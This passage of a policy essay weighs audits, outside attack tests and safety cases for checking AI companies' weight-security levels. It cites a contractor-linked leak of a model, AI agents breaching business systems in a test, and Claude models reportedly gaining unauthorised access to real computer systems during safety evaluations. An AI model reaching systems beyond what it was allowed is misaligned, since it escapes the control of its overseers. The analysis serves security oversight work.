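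Companies should be penalized for false claims about their security, not for security gaps. A company that expects a fine for every weakness it reports will learn not to look for weaknesses, as the grid standards' co-author warned. One reason to share some results only with regulators is that a public register of AI companies' levels could direct thieves to the company with the weakest security. He pointed out a similar risk for the grid, where attackers could use public information to find power facilities that face fewer security requirements.

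### The April 2026 access to Mythos Preview

A real breach can help show which of the two complaints matters more. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to a limited group of companies so they could fix their software before criminals gained similar tools. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, Anthropic confirmed it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment. It had detected no breach beyond that environment.

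*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report of the incident. A handful of people in a private Discord chat, one of whom worked for an Anthropic contractor, gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. They guessed its location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up. They reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks, but they had used it continuously and still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

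David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across about 40 companies probably had legitimate access, so a leak was almost inevitable. He also concluded that China must already have the model, but he inferred this from the Discord group's success and offered no direct evidence.

The group didn't copy the weights, so the incident doesn't refute a claim to SL3. It is still relevant to the checklist charge because a thief after the weights could also start with a contractor. The benchmarks already call for the security team to review every new vendor at SL2, and for suppliers' security to match the company's own at SL3.

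A company could tick both lines by reading the vendor's security documents. Whatever review Anthropic did, it didn't prevent this access. A tester with a contractor's login and some knowledge of Anthropic's naming habits might well have found the problem before the Discord group did. In this case the list covered the right subject, but Anthropic needed a better way to check that the measure worked.

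The incident also shows that a company can keep its rating despite security lapses. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes the breach as perhaps the most significant of several recent lapses at Anthropic, which it says "demonstrate a low baseline security posture", yet it still estimated that the frontier companies were at SL3. Without a published test for that level, a reader can't tell what kind of incident would have lowered the rating.

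### Three ways to check a level

An assessor can check a claimed level by auditing the company's controls, attacking its systems, or reviewing a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers use them in fields such as nuclear power and aviation.

| Method | What the assessor learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
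| External audit | Whether the company has the measures it claims | The auditor may check the wording and miss routes that no line covers |
| Attack by outsiders | Whether this team can get in now | A failed attack proves little if the team is weak, and the result goes out of date |
| Safety case | Why the company expects attackers to fail | The company writes it, and few reviewers may know enough to challenge it |

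Attack tests come closest to RAND's definitions, but their value depends on the testers. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a company meets SL3. A skilled team would get in 90 per cent of the time if the company fell short and 20 per cent of the time if it didn't. If the team fails, the official should raise the estimate to 89 per cent. A weaker team might get in only 30 per cent of the time in the first case and 5 per cent in the second, so its failure would raise the estimate only to 58 per cent. A company could satisfy a checklist by hiring the cheapest testers and learn little about its security, so RAND is right to specify an elite, well-funded team at SL3.

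A test of Anthropic, reported in October 2026, shows the value and the limits of this method. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* describes how researchers at Cathedral, a cybersecurity start-up, tried for a few days to break in and failed. They then deployed AI agents, which got in through flaws in third-party business software in less than 12 hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and Slack messages. Anthropic says Cathedral accessed only a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, and no source code or weights.

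If Cathedral had stopped after the first few days, Anthropic would have passed. The result changed when the testers switched tools, so a pass from a year ago may be weak evidence of security against attackers who now have better AI agents. The test also gives little evidence about the security of the weights, because reaching a company's salary records is very different from reaching its most protected servers.

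The two companies disagree about how the test went. According to UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours*, the test took place under a programme that lets independent researchers look for vulnerabilities. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and accuses Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral, which sells cyber operations to the US government, benefits from a dramatic result, and Anthropic from a mild one. A test that decides whether a company has reached a security level needs rules that both sides accept in advance and a report by someone with no stake in the outcome.

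Outside review can also come after a failure. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged "a failure of operational security" after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during safety evaluations, and planned to work with METR on an independent review. In the three incidents Anthropic had reported in July, the models reached the internet because a third party's evaluation environment was misconfigured. As with the vendor in April and the business software in October, the weak point was outside Anthropic's own systems. An auditor who examined only those systems could have missed all three weaknesses.

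Safety cases suit RAND's definitions better than audits do, because the company has to explain why a class of attacker would probably fail on each route to the weights. If the company leaves out a route, such as a contractor's login, its argument has a gap even if no benchmark mentions that route. But a safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. After an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that its safety case had been little more than box-ticking and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

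The three methods work better together. The company would write the safety case, and an auditor would check the facts behind it, such as where every copy of the weights is. The auditor would then choose the least convincing parts for an outside team to attack. The company shouldn't make that choice, since it could send the testers to its strongest defences.

Testing by simulated attack would be excessive at SL1 and SL2, where an audit is probably enough. At SL4 and SL5 it would need government help, since few private testers can imitate a foreign intelligence agency.

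The government-run regime that Mitch and colleagues outlined would also protect whistleblowers, which addresses box-ticking more directly than another inspection would. Employees know whether a company follows the rules all year, while an assessor may visit for only a week and see it at its best.
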